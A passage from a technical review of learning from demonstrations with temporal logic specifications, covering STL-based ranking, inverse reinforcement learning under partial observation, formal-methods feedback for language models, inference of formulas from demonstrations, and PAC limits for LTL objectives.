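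A movement that satisfies the formula in training may violate it when an object is in a slightly different place. Before each update, the program searches near the training example for the starting conditions most likely to cause a violation, and trains the network on those. These conditions resemble the counterexamples in Zhou and Li's method, but the search can miss violations, so it doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy the formula.

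Innes and Ramamoorthy first tested four requirements on curves in a plane, with w = 1. The table gives averages for single demonstrations.

| Requirement | Violation without formula | Violation with formula | Distance from demonstration without formula | Distance with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an obstacle | 0.0695 | 0.0003 | 0.0046 | 0.0127 |
| Visit two points | 0.1257 | 0.0228 | 0.0035 | 0.0228 |
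| Stay within bounds | 0.0272 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 | 0.0079 |
| Obey a speed limit | 0.0098 | 0.0090 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 |

The method almost eliminated the violation for the obstacle and the bounds but barely changed it for the speed limit, although they conclude that it almost eliminates the violation in all four cases. On new inputs, the search for violations helped most with the bounds, reducing the average violation from 0.0022 to 0.0002, and made little difference for the speed limit.

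In the pouring task, the violation fell from 0.0833 to 0.0038. The robot held the cup level for longer and also moved it to the container sooner, so more of the demonstrated tipping was allowed.

These figures measure average violation, not success rate. A robot that clips the edge of an obstacle on every run has a very small average violation but a satisfaction probability of zero. The paper does not report how many movements fully satisfied their formulas.

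### Ranking demonstrations with signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, is designed for real-valued quantities such as position and speed. Its temporal operators have time limits, so F[0,5] (x ≥ 4) means that x reaches at least 4 within the first five time units. A run either satisfies or violates an STL formula, and a number called robustness measures how strongly it does so. Robustness follows the same rules as the degrees of satisfaction described earlier.

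Suppose a robot is at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 5 at steps 0 to 6. The robustness of F[0,5] (x ≥ 4) is 3.8 − 4 = −0.2, because the robot's highest position by step 5 is 3.8, and it passes 4 one step too late. For φ U ψ, the value at each step is the smaller of ψ's robustness at that step and φ's lowest robustness before it. The formula's robustness is the largest of these values.

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, used robustness to judge demonstrations. The user divides the requirements into hard ones, such as avoiding obstacles, and soft ones, such as reaching the goal quickly, and states which depend on which. Each requirement's score is the total number of requirements minus the number it depends on, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. In a grid task with three requirements, avoiding obstacles scores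 3, reaching the goal 2 and being fast 1, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The score of a demonstration is the weighted sum of its robustness values. If the demonstration satisfies every hard requirement, each state along its path receives a share of the score, and later states receive larger shares. If it violates a hard requirement, the score is negative and is assigned only to the states where the violation occurs, so a failed demonstration still helps the learner identify states to avoid. The learner multiplies each demonstration's rewards by its rank, with the best demonstration ranked highest, and adds the results.

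As written, the speed requirement cannot favour faster demonstrations. It is F[0,T] (t ≤ T_goal), where t is the time and T_goal is the duration of the shortest route. Every run satisfies it at t = 0, whether or not the robot ever reaches the goal, and it adds the same amount to every score on a given map. F[0,T_goal] (distance to goal < 1) would express the intended requirement.

During training, the agent also receives the robustness of its run so far as an extra reward at every step. Puranic and colleagues compare this to potential-based reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. But that method rewards changes in a potential, whereas here an agent can keep collecting the bonus by waiting at a distance from obstacles. With their discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step can total up to 100, which could outweigh the reward for finishing.

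The agents did reach their goals in the experiments, and the method needed few demonstrations. Puranic and colleagues compared it with maximum-causal-entropy IRL, which infers a reward from demonstrations alone:

| Task | Demonstrations, maximum-causal-entropy IRL | Demonstrations, STL ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7-by-7 grid | 150 | 5 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 by 4 | 150 | 4 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 by 8 | 800 | 5 |
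| Mountain car | 10–20 | 2–3 |

This comparison understates how much information the STL method uses, because its formulas already identify the goal and the obstacles, which the other learner has to infer from the demonstrations. The results show that a formula can replace many demonstrations, but not that ranking is the best way to use that formula. Puranic and colleagues tested the final policies only by running them, though they say that verifying them would be ideal.

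### When the expert sees more than the learner

Even a perfect demonstration can mislead a learner that sees less than the expert. Suppose a robot starts in one of two equally likely rooms that look the same to it, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. An expert who knows which room the robot is in always chooses the correct side. The robot can't tell the rooms apart, so its first move is correct at most half the time, however many demonstrations it has studied.

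Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* with a partially observable MDP (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent receives an observation z with probability O(z | s) instead of seeing the state s, and it has to choose its action from what it has observed. Memory is useful even for simple tasks because earlier observations can reveal where the agent is.

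The method looks for a policy whose expected feature totals match the demonstrator's. Many policies may match, so it chooses the one with the highest causal entropy, which is the most random. This avoids assuming anything about the demonstrator that the demonstrations don't show. The policy must also satisfy the temporal logic formula with probability at least λ.

The program alternates between two steps. It first finds the policy that maximises causal entropy plus return under the current reward, subject to the formula. It then compares the policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's and adjusts the reward. If the policy drives on gravel more than the demonstrator did, for example, the weight on gravel falls. In the two-room example, the totals can never match, so the weight on reaching the exit would keep growing. The formula constraint avoids this problem because it applies to what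 the learner can achieve with its own observations, not to what the expert achieved with better ones.

### A sequence of linear programs

Finding the best policy is the hard step. Let N(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and N(s, a) the corresponding number of times the agent takes action a there. In an ordinary MDP, the return is a weighted sum of the N(s, a), and the visits obey linear equations. Causal entropy is concave in these numbers, so the whole problem is convex. Partial observation adds another condition:

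N(s, a) = N(s) · Σ O(z | s) · π(a | z), summed over observations z

Both N(s) and π(a | z) are unknown, and multiplying them makes the problem nonconvex. Djeumou and colleagues replace the product with a linear approximation around the current policy. If N(s) is currently 10 and the probability of an action is 0.5, the approximation at 12 and 0.6 is 10 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 7, and the true product is 7.2. The error is the product of the two changes, so it is small when the steps are small. The program initially lets each action's probability change by only about 1%. Djeumou and colleagues approximate the entropy in the same way, so each round becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve even when it is large.

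The approximate visit counts may not match the accompanying policy. A verification step therefore keeps only the policy, calculates its true visit counts and checks whether the true objective has improved. If it has, the program accepts the policy and allows larger steps. Otherwise, it returns to the previous policy and tries smaller steps. This prevents errors from building up over the rounds, but the result may be only a local optimum.

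To include the formula, the program uses the product of the model and an automaton for the formula, and adds a second, undiscounted set of visit counts. The probability of satisfying the formula is the expected number of first arrivals at states where success is certain.

However, the method lets a policy fall short of the threshold λ, with a penalty, so that every linear program has a solution. In the 2021 experiments the penalty was 10 times the shortfall, so a policy with a satisfaction probability of 0.85 instead of 0.9 lost only 0.5 from its objective, and a better fit to the inferred reward could outweigh that loss. The verification step calculates the true satisfaction probability, so a designer can check whether the final policy meets the threshold.

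### The maze and the Avoid game

In the maze, the agent must reach an exit quickly and avoid traps. It sees only the walls around its current cell, and six corridor cells look identical. The specification was G not bad, with λ = 0.9, and the learner had 10 demonstrations.

Without the formula, a memoryless learner earned 57% less when its expert could see the whole maze than when the expert's view was also limited. Adding the formula almost eliminated this difference. Giving the learner ten memory states instead of the formula reduced the loss to 18%, so the 57% loss came from lacking both memory and the formula.

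An extended paper, *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), also tested the formula without demonstrations. When the agent only had to satisfy G not bad, it mostly stayed where it was, which avoids the traps but never reaches the exit. When the true penalty for each step was added, the agent achieved a reward of 47.83, the best possible with its limited view. So in this maze, the demonstrations were needed only to convey that time matters. The earlier grid experiment also raised the question of how much demonstrations add to planning from a formula.

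In Avoid, the agent must reach an exit without being detected by two players who patrol unknown routes. Without a specification, it learned to avoid the players but not to leave. It stood still until a player came near, losing reward at every step. With the specification "avoid detection until reaching the exit" and λ = 0.98, it learned an optimal policy.

The formula brought no improvement in Intercept, where the agent has to catch a player before that player escapes. Djeumou and colleagues explain that memoryless policies were already optimal there and that the reward features could fully express the task.

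The linear programs made it possible to solve larger problems. On a version of Evade, a pursuit game, with 36,361 states, the method found a policy within an hour, while the established solvers found none. On the small maze, the solver SARSOP did better, scoring 47.83 in 0.24 seconds, compared with 46.32 in about two seconds for the new method with ten memory states. All these experiments assume the learner knows the exact transition and observation probabilities.

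### The ground robot

The extended paper also describes a simulated Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled robot, driving through a village. The model has 3,350 states. The robot sees four grid cells in each direction and identifies the terrain correctly with probability 0.9. An expert drove it to a waypoint 10 times, preferring road to grass and grass to gravel, but often crossing gravel anyway. The specification was (not gravel) U goal, with λ = 0.9.

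The demonstrations in this experiment conflict with the formula, which makes it a harder test than the 2017 experiment. The learner with the formula reached a target without driving on gravel, while the learner without it failed to avoid the gravel. The learner with the formula also did much better under the reward that the researchers used as the true one. (The paper gives a 294% difference, but that sentence seems to swap the two learners, judging by the rest of the discussion.) The true reward penalises gravel by 30 and grass by only 2, so it strongly favours a learner told to avoid gravel. The paper shows routes and total rewards, but does not give the satisfaction probability.

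### Strong and weak until

Under the standard definition of "until", the formula (not gravel) U goal requires the robot to reach the goal. Djeumou and colleagues remark that it does not necessarily do so, but they use the standard definition when they define F φ ("eventually φ") as "true U φ". If "until" did not require its second part to happen, "eventually goal" would be true of every run.

The operator that does not require the goal is "weak until", usually written W. The formula φ W ψ means that either φ U ψ holds or φ holds for ever. Their explanation in words, that the robot should avoid gravel if it reaches the goal, is weaker still:

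| Run | not gravel U goal | not gravel W goal | "If it reaches the goal, no gravel before it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives over grass to the goal | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Crosses gravel, then reaches the goal | violated | violated | violated |
| Parks on grass for ever | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Drives on gravel and never reaches the goal | violated | violated | satisfied |

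A policy that parks the robot on grass has a satisfaction probability of 0 under the first formula and 1 under the other two. The paper's method computes the probability of reaching a target state, which matches the standard "until". The constraint is therefore stronger than Djeumou and colleagues say. A policy that meets it reaches the goal without touching gravel at least 90% of the time.

The same distinction matters in Avoid. Under weak until, an agent could satisfy the specification by hiding forever, which is close to what it did without a formula. Strong until rules this out, which probably explains much of the improvement.

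Innes and Ramamoorthy's violation measure has the opposite problem. They describe "until" as requiring the first part to hold until the second does, and state that a violation of zero guarantees satisfaction. But their equation for "until" gives zero whenever the first part always holds, even if the second never does, so it measures weak until. None of their experiments uses "until". If experts can confuse the two versions in their own papers, other users are likely to as well. A later section covers how people misread formulas.

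### Ranking the outputs of language models

Temporal logic has since become the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on language models, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) also applied the idea of ranking behaviour by formulas to language models, replacing the people who normally compare a model's answers.

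Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, answered prompts asking for the steps of a driving task, such as turning right at a traffic light. A program converted each answer into a small automaton that controls the car. A model checker then tested this controller in a model of the junction against 15 traffic rules. Of two answers to the same task, the one that satisfied more rules was preferred. About 3,000 such pairs served as training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without fitting a separate reward function. After training, the share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to 90%.

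The checker found errors that a person could easily overlook. In one answer, the car checks for traffic from the left, then for pedestrians, and then turns, so the controller doesn't detect another car that arrives from the left during the pedestrian check. After training, the model's answer put both checks into the same step, and the resulting controller satisfied all 15 rules.

However, the ranking gives every rule the same importance, so a plan that breaks only the rule about pedestrians ranks above one that breaks two minor rules. A plan can also satisfy many rules without completing the car's task. For example, a car that never moves satisfies all five rules that the paper prints as examples, including "do not go straight unless the light is green" and "if there is a pedestrian, eventually stop".

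Ufuk Topcu, a co-author of the 2017 grid method, worked on this system and several successors. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024) applies the approach to robot programs and proves that combining verified plans preserves their safety, so the checker doesn't have to examine the combined plan. Fine-tuning increased the probability of a compliant plan by 30 percent.

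Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, keep the model's parameters fixed and use the share of violated rules to improve its prompt. A second language model reads the failures and suggests changes to the prompt. On test tasks with 15 driving rules, the resulting plans satisfied 86% of the rules, or 95% when the prompt also included worked examples. Fine-tuning on rankings did best, at 97.8%. Putting the rules in the prompt gave only 1.3%, so low that many of the plans may have been invalid rather than unsafe.

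*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to the 2021 ranking of demonstrations, and Jyotirmoy Deshmukh worked on both. It trains a model that controls a simulated drone from camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and an STL formula. The model first imitates runs that satisfy their formulas. It then learns from pairs of runs with the same instruction and similar starting conditions, where one run clearly satisfies the formula and the other clearly violates it. The user can supply a new formula for each run, provided it does not conflict with the instruction.

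Wang and colleagues measure success at the instructed task separately from satisfaction of the formula, so a drone that satisfied its formula by hovering in place would not count as successful. Across their tests, satisfaction was 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points higher than with the original model, which did not receive the formula, while task success fell by at most 1.8 points.

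## Inferring the formula as well as the reward, 2017 to 2026

In the methods described so far, the formula came from someone who knew both the task and temporal logic, but many people know only the task. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, point out that people who can't write a formula may still be able to judge whether a particular run is acceptable. Since 2017, researchers have tried to infer formulas from such judgements or from demonstrations.

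They also hoped that formulas would be easier to understand and reuse than inferred rewards. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, repeat two criticisms of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL): that people find the inferred rewards hard to understand and correct, and that some moral and social goals depend on the order of events in ways that a reward on states cannot represent.

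*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a reward that fails when the map changes. A robot has to reach a charger without touching lava. Under the reward that IRL inferred from demonstrations, with γ = 0.69, the best policy avoided the lava and reached a charger. After one charger was removed from the map, the best policy under the same reward went through lava. With such heavy discounting, a short route through lava can earn more reward than a long safe one. Any route through lava, however short, violates the formula "reach a charger and never touch lava".

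Formulas are also easier to combine than rewards. An agent that satisfies two formulas joined by "and" has done both tasks, but an agent that maximises the sum of two rewards may neglect one task, depending on the relative sizes of the rewards.

### Choosing among the formulas that fit

The formula "true" fits any demonstrations because every run satisfies it, just as a reward of zero fits any demonstrations in IRL. A very long formula that only the demonstrated runs satisfy also fits them. An inference method has to find a useful formula between these two extremes.

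Kasenberg and Scheutz use a violation cost, which is the smallest discounted number of steps one must delete from a run so that the rest satisfies the formula. With a discount factor of 0.9, a run that breaks G safe only at its second step has a violation cost of 0.9. Their program searches for short formulas under which the demonstrations have a much lower violation cost than random behaviour. The formula "true" gives both a violation cost of 0, so it does not explain the demonstrations.

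The program can compare either the states the demonstrator reached or the actions the demonstrator chose. In one experiment, each attempt to reach a good state had a 0.01 probability of success. The demonstrator's goal was G good, and one of 30 attempts succeeded. When the program compared states, it found G good in only two of 20 searches and usually returned G false, which no run can satisfy. When it compared actions, it found G good in all 20.

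In another experiment, a robot had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The program never recovered this rule, returning instead "the room is always clean" and "the room is clean again and again". Kasenberg and Scheutz consider these arguably better descriptions because they are simpler and produce the same behaviour. The behaviour is the same in this environment because vacuuming is the only way to remove dirt, but the rules could require different behaviour elsewhere. The method was also slow, taking about nine hours for a world with 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that IRL could easily have found a suitable reward in both experiments, and probably faster.

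Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues replaced the violation cost with two numbers. One is p, the share of the demonstrations that satisfy the formula. The other is q, the probability that random actions satisfy it. With n demonstrations, the score is

n · [p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))]

if p is at least q, and 0 otherwise. This measures how surprising the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator had acted at random.

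With five demonstrations, the formula "true" has p = q = 1 and scores 0. A formula that all five satisfy and random actions satisfy 10% of the time scores 11.5. A formula that only four of the five satisfy, but random actions satisfy 1% of the time, scores 15.9. The method can therefore choose a stricter formula even if one demonstration violates it.

When a stricter formula implies a looser one, random actions can't satisfy the stricter one more often. So if the same demonstrations satisfy both, the program can save time by skipping the looser one. In the experiment, the robot started with the rules that it had to recharge and avoid lava. The program had to infer a further rule from five demonstrations, that if the robot stepped in water, it had to dry off before recharging. The program found exactly this rule among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds, and computed q for only 172 of them.

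The preference for strict formulas also risks overfitting the demonstrations. If the candidates included "follow one of these five paths exactly", that formula would be chosen, since all the demonstrations satisfy it and random actions almost never do. The list of candidates prevents this by leaving such formulas out, so whoever writes the list still determines much of the result.

### A probability for each formula

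In 2018, Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, computed a probability distribution over formulas instead of choosing one. Their candidates combine three kinds of clause:

- a condition that must always hold, such as keeping away from a threat
- a sub-task that the agent must complete
- a required order between two sub-tasks

The designer supplies the possible conditions and sub-tasks, and the program infers which clauses belong in the formula. It starts with a prior probability for each formula. A demonstration that satisfies a formula counts twice as much for each additional clause the formula has, because a stricter formula is less likely to hold by chance. Adding a clause that ten demonstrations satisfy therefore makes a formula 1,024 times as probable, relative to the same formula without it. A demonstration that violates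 a formula counts heavily against it.

In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) had six people set a dinner table 71 times in all. The intended rules were to keep one's wrists away from the centrepiece, place all the required pieces, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With one prior, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With another, which favoured long sequences of steps, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to be placed before the spoon.

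Nobody had intended this rule, but people had placed the fork first in 67 of the 71 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues set the penalty so that one violation would cancel about four confirmations, which meant the four exceptions were too few to outweigh the other 67 demonstrations.

They say such extra rules do not lead to incorrect behaviour, which is true if a robot only uses the formula to set the table. But if the formula is the success criterion, the four demonstrations with the spoon first count as failures, even though they set the table correctly.

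The 2021 version of the method can also learn from bad runs. This is useful in air-combat exercises, one of its applications, where a mission commander judges whether each exercise achieved its objectives. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) likewise updates the distribution with runs that a teacher has labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

A learner can also get more evidence from good demonstrations. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) assumes that the demonstrator is trying to keep some cost low, although the learner is uncertain what that cost is. If the learner can find a run with a much lower cost than the demonstration, that run probably violates the formula. The learner can then rule out formulas that allow it, even though nobody demonstrated a failure.

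### Inferring an automaton and a reward together

Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) inferred both the structure of the task and a reward in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu, who developed the 2017 grid method, also worked on this method. The new method doesn't need a formula in advance, but it needs a list of sub-goals and a labelling function that identifies them.

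The method infers the automaton directly rather than from a formula, using L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* checks whether particular sequences of sub-goals complete the task. It treats two sequences as leading to the same automaton state unless some continuation makes one succeed and the other fail.

In the key-and-door task, adding "door" to an empty sequence gives a failure, while adding it to "key" gives a success, so the automaton needs different states for "no key yet" and "has key". Adding "key, door" to an empty sequence gives a success, but adding it to "door" gives a failure, so the automaton also needs a failure state. Continuing in this way produces the four-state automaton worked out earlier by hand.

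The whole method alternates between learning the automaton and learning the reward:

1. L* proposes a sequence of sub-goals. The demonstrator carries it out, and the environment reports whether this completed the task. If nobody can carry out the sequence, the answer is no.
2. For each sequence that completes the task, the demonstrator provides several demonstrations.
3. L* builds an automaton from the answers.
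4. The program combines this automaton with the environment to make a product MDP, and IRL learns a reward there from the demonstrations.
5. The program runs the resulting policy many times and asks the environment how often it completes the task. If the success rate is high enough, learning stops. Otherwise, the program searches for a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly, gives it to L* and starts again.

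The reward is a neural network whose inputs are the seven-by-seven area around the agent, the automaton state and the action. As in the 2017 method, training maximizes the probability of the demonstrations, but the model of the demonstrator now includes a bonus for randomness, so each reward determines exactly one policy.

The success rate can be low even when the automaton is correct, because IRL may have learned a poor reward on it. In that case, there is no misclassified sequence to find, and more queries to L* would not help. The success rate can also be high when the automaton is wrong, because the policy may never produce the sequences that the automaton misclassifies.

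The experiments used a simulated aircraft in a grid with four kinds of region: buildings, trees, barrels and stones. In the hardest task, the aircraft had to visit all four in that order and then return to buildings, and any other order was a failure. At one stage, the inferred automaton accepted the correct sequence but also some that began with mistakes, such as going from buildings straight to barrels before starting again. Further queries corrected this. In all three tasks, the method found a correct automaton within three rounds.

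Memarian and colleagues compared the method with two others. One was IRL without memory. The other gave IRL four bits of memory, each recording whether the aircraft had visited one kind of region. After training on one map, the methods had the following success rates on ten new maps:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 3 (five visits in order) |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred automaton and reward | 0.95 | 0.96 |
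| IRL with four memory bits | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| IRL without memory | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The four bits were enough for the simpler tasks, including task 2, where the success rate was 0.89. Memarian and colleagues say the bits failed on task 3 because they cannot represent a second visit to the same kind of region. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bits change from 0000 to 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111 on a correct run, and a policy could still use them to choose each destination, including the return to buildings. But the bits do not change when the task is complete, and they can't distinguish a correct order from a wrong one. Either problem could make the reward harder to learn.

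The results show that the right memory matters, but they provide less evidence about the learned reward. Like the 2017 grid method, this method was not compared with planning directly from the automaton, so it is unclear what the demonstrations added once the automaton was known.

Memarian and colleagues also do not report how many queries the demonstrator had to answer. For an automaton with seven states and four kinds of region, as in task 3, the standard version of L* needs answers for at least 29 sequences. Getting these answers is easy in a simulator but could be tedious with a real aircraft.

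### Inferring a constraint when the reward is known

In *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025), the designer supplies the reward for the task, and the program infers only the rule that the demonstrator followed while pursuing it. For example, the reward might encourage a robot to reach a goal, while the demonstrations show that it must avoid blue regions until it has visited a green one.

The program alternates between inferring a formula and training a policy. A genetic algorithm changes and recombines formulas, including their numerical thresholds, to find one that all the demonstrations satisfy and that rules out as many of the earlier policies' runs as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to earn as much reward as possible under this formula. If the new policy finds a high-reward shortcut that the demonstrators avoided, the next formula should rule it out.

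Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on two navigation tasks, wiping a surface, and inserting a peg into a shallow hole. ILCL learned from 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the others. They compared it with five methods that infer constraints or rewards without temporal logic, and scored every method against the true formula, which the learners never saw. ILCL violated the formula least often. On new maps and surfaces, the other methods violated it in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one method on the wiping task, and that method often got stuck at the start.

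ILCL still failed often on some tasks. With new hole angles, 63.3% of its peg insertions broke the true rule at some point, although usually by a small amount. Cho and colleagues blame this partly on the training method, which lets the policy break the formula slightly in return for more reward. A real robot arm also inserted the peg at three new angles after four hours of training for each, but this demonstration did not measure the success rate.

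Cho and colleagues tested the inferred formulas separately from the policies. For each of four inferred formulas, they selected 1,000 runs that satisfied it and checked them against the true formula. The share of runs that violated the true formula was 1.3% and 18.5% for the two navigation tasks, 0% for the wiping task and 11.2% for the peg task.

The 18.5% rate comes from a task in which the robot must visit red, green and blue regions in that order. The inferred formula has the form (…) U red, so any run that starts in a red region satisfies it, whatever happens afterwards. This may account for some of the violations.

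### Noisy records

Sensors sometimes record a run incorrectly, so a good run can appear to break the rule. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) allow for this in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* by considering every run that differs from the recorded one in at most k facts. For a two-step run with two possible facts at each step, k = 1 gives five versions: the original and four with one fact changed. The program looks for the shortest formula that correctly classifies at least one version of each run, and it can ignore a limited share of the runs.

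In their main example, an air conditioner must switch on at the next step whenever a room is hot and occupied:

G ((hot and occupied) → X on)

Fahim and colleagues tried four kinds of recording error. With three of them, the program returned G (on → occupied), which says that the air conditioner may be on only when the room is occupied. This reverses the rule and omits the temperature. An air conditioner that never switches on satisfies the inferred formula, even though it violates the true one whenever the room is hot and occupied.

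Fahim and colleagues also tested six common formula patterns and say the method recovered part of the temporal structure in five. That seems generous, since in two of the six it replaced "always not x" with "not x" and "eventually x" with "x", which refer only to the first step. None of the six learned formulas was equivalent to the true one. They were often closer to it than formulas learned by methods that ignore recording errors, but the method is not yet a reliable way to obtain a success criterion.

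### Asking about the runs that matter

Roy and Huang obtained much better results by choosing which runs to have judged. Their program keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the answers so far. It takes its current best guess and a rival formula, finds a run that satisfies one but not the other, and shows that run to a teacher, who judges whether it is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula.

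Suppose a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. One candidate formula requires only that every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery. The program can show the teacher a run with two pickups and then one delivery. If the teacher rejects the run, the program can rule out that formula without the teacher having to read any formulas.

Roy and Huang tested this five times on each of 36 formulas, using a simulated teacher. When the program compared its guess with every remaining rival, it found a formula equivalent to the true one in all 180 tests. It needed an average of 16.2 labelled runs when any sequence of events was possible and 12.5 when the runs had to be possible in a particular environment. These figures include the runs labelled at the start, usually ten. The program considered up to 5.1 million candidate formulas.

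The teacher could also give hints, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no harm if the program used them only to decide which rival formulas to try first. If it used them to exclude any, the success rate fell to between 54% and 74%.

The simulated teacher never mislabelled a run, and the program was given the size of the true formula to within one symbol, so human users would probably get worse results. "Equivalent" also means equivalent only within a particular environment. In a simulated taxi world, for example, the program can't distinguish "eventually deliver" from "pick up, then deliver", because delivery without a pickup is impossible there. The difference could matter if the formula is later used in another environment, much as it did for the reward in the corridor with the movable door.

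### Can an inferred formula judge an inferred reward?

A success criterion is most useful if it can show that the reward is wrong. A formula inferred from the same demonstrations as the reward may fail to do this because both can contain the same errors. In the dinner-table task, the same habit that led Shah and colleagues' program to require placing the fork first could lead IRL to reward it. The resulting policy would score well on the inferred formula, but this would not be evidence that the order matters.

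New demonstrations help if the error came from chance. Suppose two sub-tasks can be done in either order and demonstrators choose at random. The probability that five demonstrations all have the same order is 1/16. The probability that five more all repeat that order is only 1/32, so they would probably expose the mistake. New demonstrations help less if the error came from a habit. If people place the fork first 67 times out of 71, five new demonstrations will all follow the habit about 75% of the time.

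Asking a question is more effective. Someone who sees a table set correctly with the spoon placed first can say that this is acceptable, which refutes the false rule at once. The answer adds information that the demonstrations lacked, because people seldom place the spoon first.

The choice of runs to ask about matters, because random runs can miss most wrong formulas. Roy and Huang also ran a faster version of their program that compared its guess with only three rival formulas before stopping. It produced 135 wrong formulas in the simulated environments. Testing each on up to 60 random runs exposed only three of them, and testing on up to 300 exposed only 21. The formulas that passed disagreed with the true ones on at most 0.2% of random runs.

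An inferred formula with an error rate of 0.2% on random behaviour can still misclassify a particular policy's behaviour far more often, because a trained agent does not act at random. If the reward encourages behaviour that the formula wrongly accepts, the agent may produce it on every run.

Memarian and colleagues avoid much of this problem by measuring success with the environment's yes-or-no answers, not with the inferred automaton. This test can therefore expose an error that the automaton and the reward share. It is not completely separate from training, since they used the same kind of feedback to build the automaton, select the demonstrations and decide when to stop. The ten new maps provide a better check. But if the feedback were wrong, neither the queries nor the final test would reveal it.

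When someone instead supplies the formula and the agent trains on it, as in the 2017 grid method, a satisfaction probability computed from a correct model still correctly measures how often the policy satisfies the formula, even if training aimed to maximise it. The probability covers every run the policy could produce, whereas an exam score can mislead if the student trained on the same questions and may have memorised the answers.

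However, the score cannot reveal a requirement that the formula leaves out. In the earlier case where the designer forgets the key, the best policy for the incomplete formula goes straight to the door. It scores 0.9 on that formula, but its true probability of success is 0. Training on the formula makes the omission more harmful because it pushes the agent towards whatever the formula fails to forbid. A person who knows the task could see the problem by watching a single run.

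## What finite experience can guarantee, 2021 to 2026

A model checker needs the transition probabilities to score a policy exactly or find the best one for a formula. An agent that learns by trial and error has only the transitions it has observed. By 2021, many algorithms could learn policies for temporal formulas this way, some with proofs that the policy becomes optimal in the limit. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that for most formulas, such an algorithm can guarantee nothing useful after a finite number of observations without further knowledge of the environment.

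### Probably approximately correct

The guarantee comes from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A policy is ε-optimal if its probability of satisfying the specification is within ε of the best any policy can achieve. A learning algorithm is PAC if, after observing N transitions, it returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ.

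N can depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions. It cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because an agent that doesn't know them could not work out when to stop. The same N must therefore be enough in every environment of a given size. Algorithms with such a bound exist for discounted rewards.

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "Safe now and at the next step" and "reach the goal within 50 steps" are finitary. F goal is co-safe, so every successful run satisfies it after finitely many steps, but it is not finitary because there is no upper limit on how many steps that can take. G not obstacle, G F goal and the key-and-door formula are not finitary either.

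Finitary formulas are learnable because the product MDP turns them into an ordinary reward problem with a deadline, in which the agent receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for success and each episode stops after H steps. PAC algorithms for such problems already existed. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the amount of data they need as roughly proportional to S·A·H³/ε², for S states and A actions. Doubling the deadline can therefore require eight times as much data, but this estimate does not depend on how rare any transition is.

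### Two environments that look the same

For all other formulas, the proof uses a pair of environments. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to state h with probability p, action 2 leads to state q with probability p, and each action otherwise leaves the agent in g. The second environment swaps the two actions. The agent can never leave h or q, and the task is F h.

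The best policy repeats the right action until it works, which succeeds with probability 1. Repeating the wrong action leads to q with probability 1. Any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, because the action that moves the agent out of g leads to h in one environment and to q in the other. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability 0.5 in both. So for any ε below 0.5, no policy is ε-optimal in both environments.

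Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, its observations are equally likely in both environments. No policy is correct in both, so in at least one of them the algorithm has at most a one-half chance of returning a correct policy.

N observations include a transition out of g with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, 10,000 observations reveal one about 1% of the time. In at least one of the two environments, the algorithm's chance of returning a near-optimal policy is then at most about 50.5%. To guarantee success with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm needs at least

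N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

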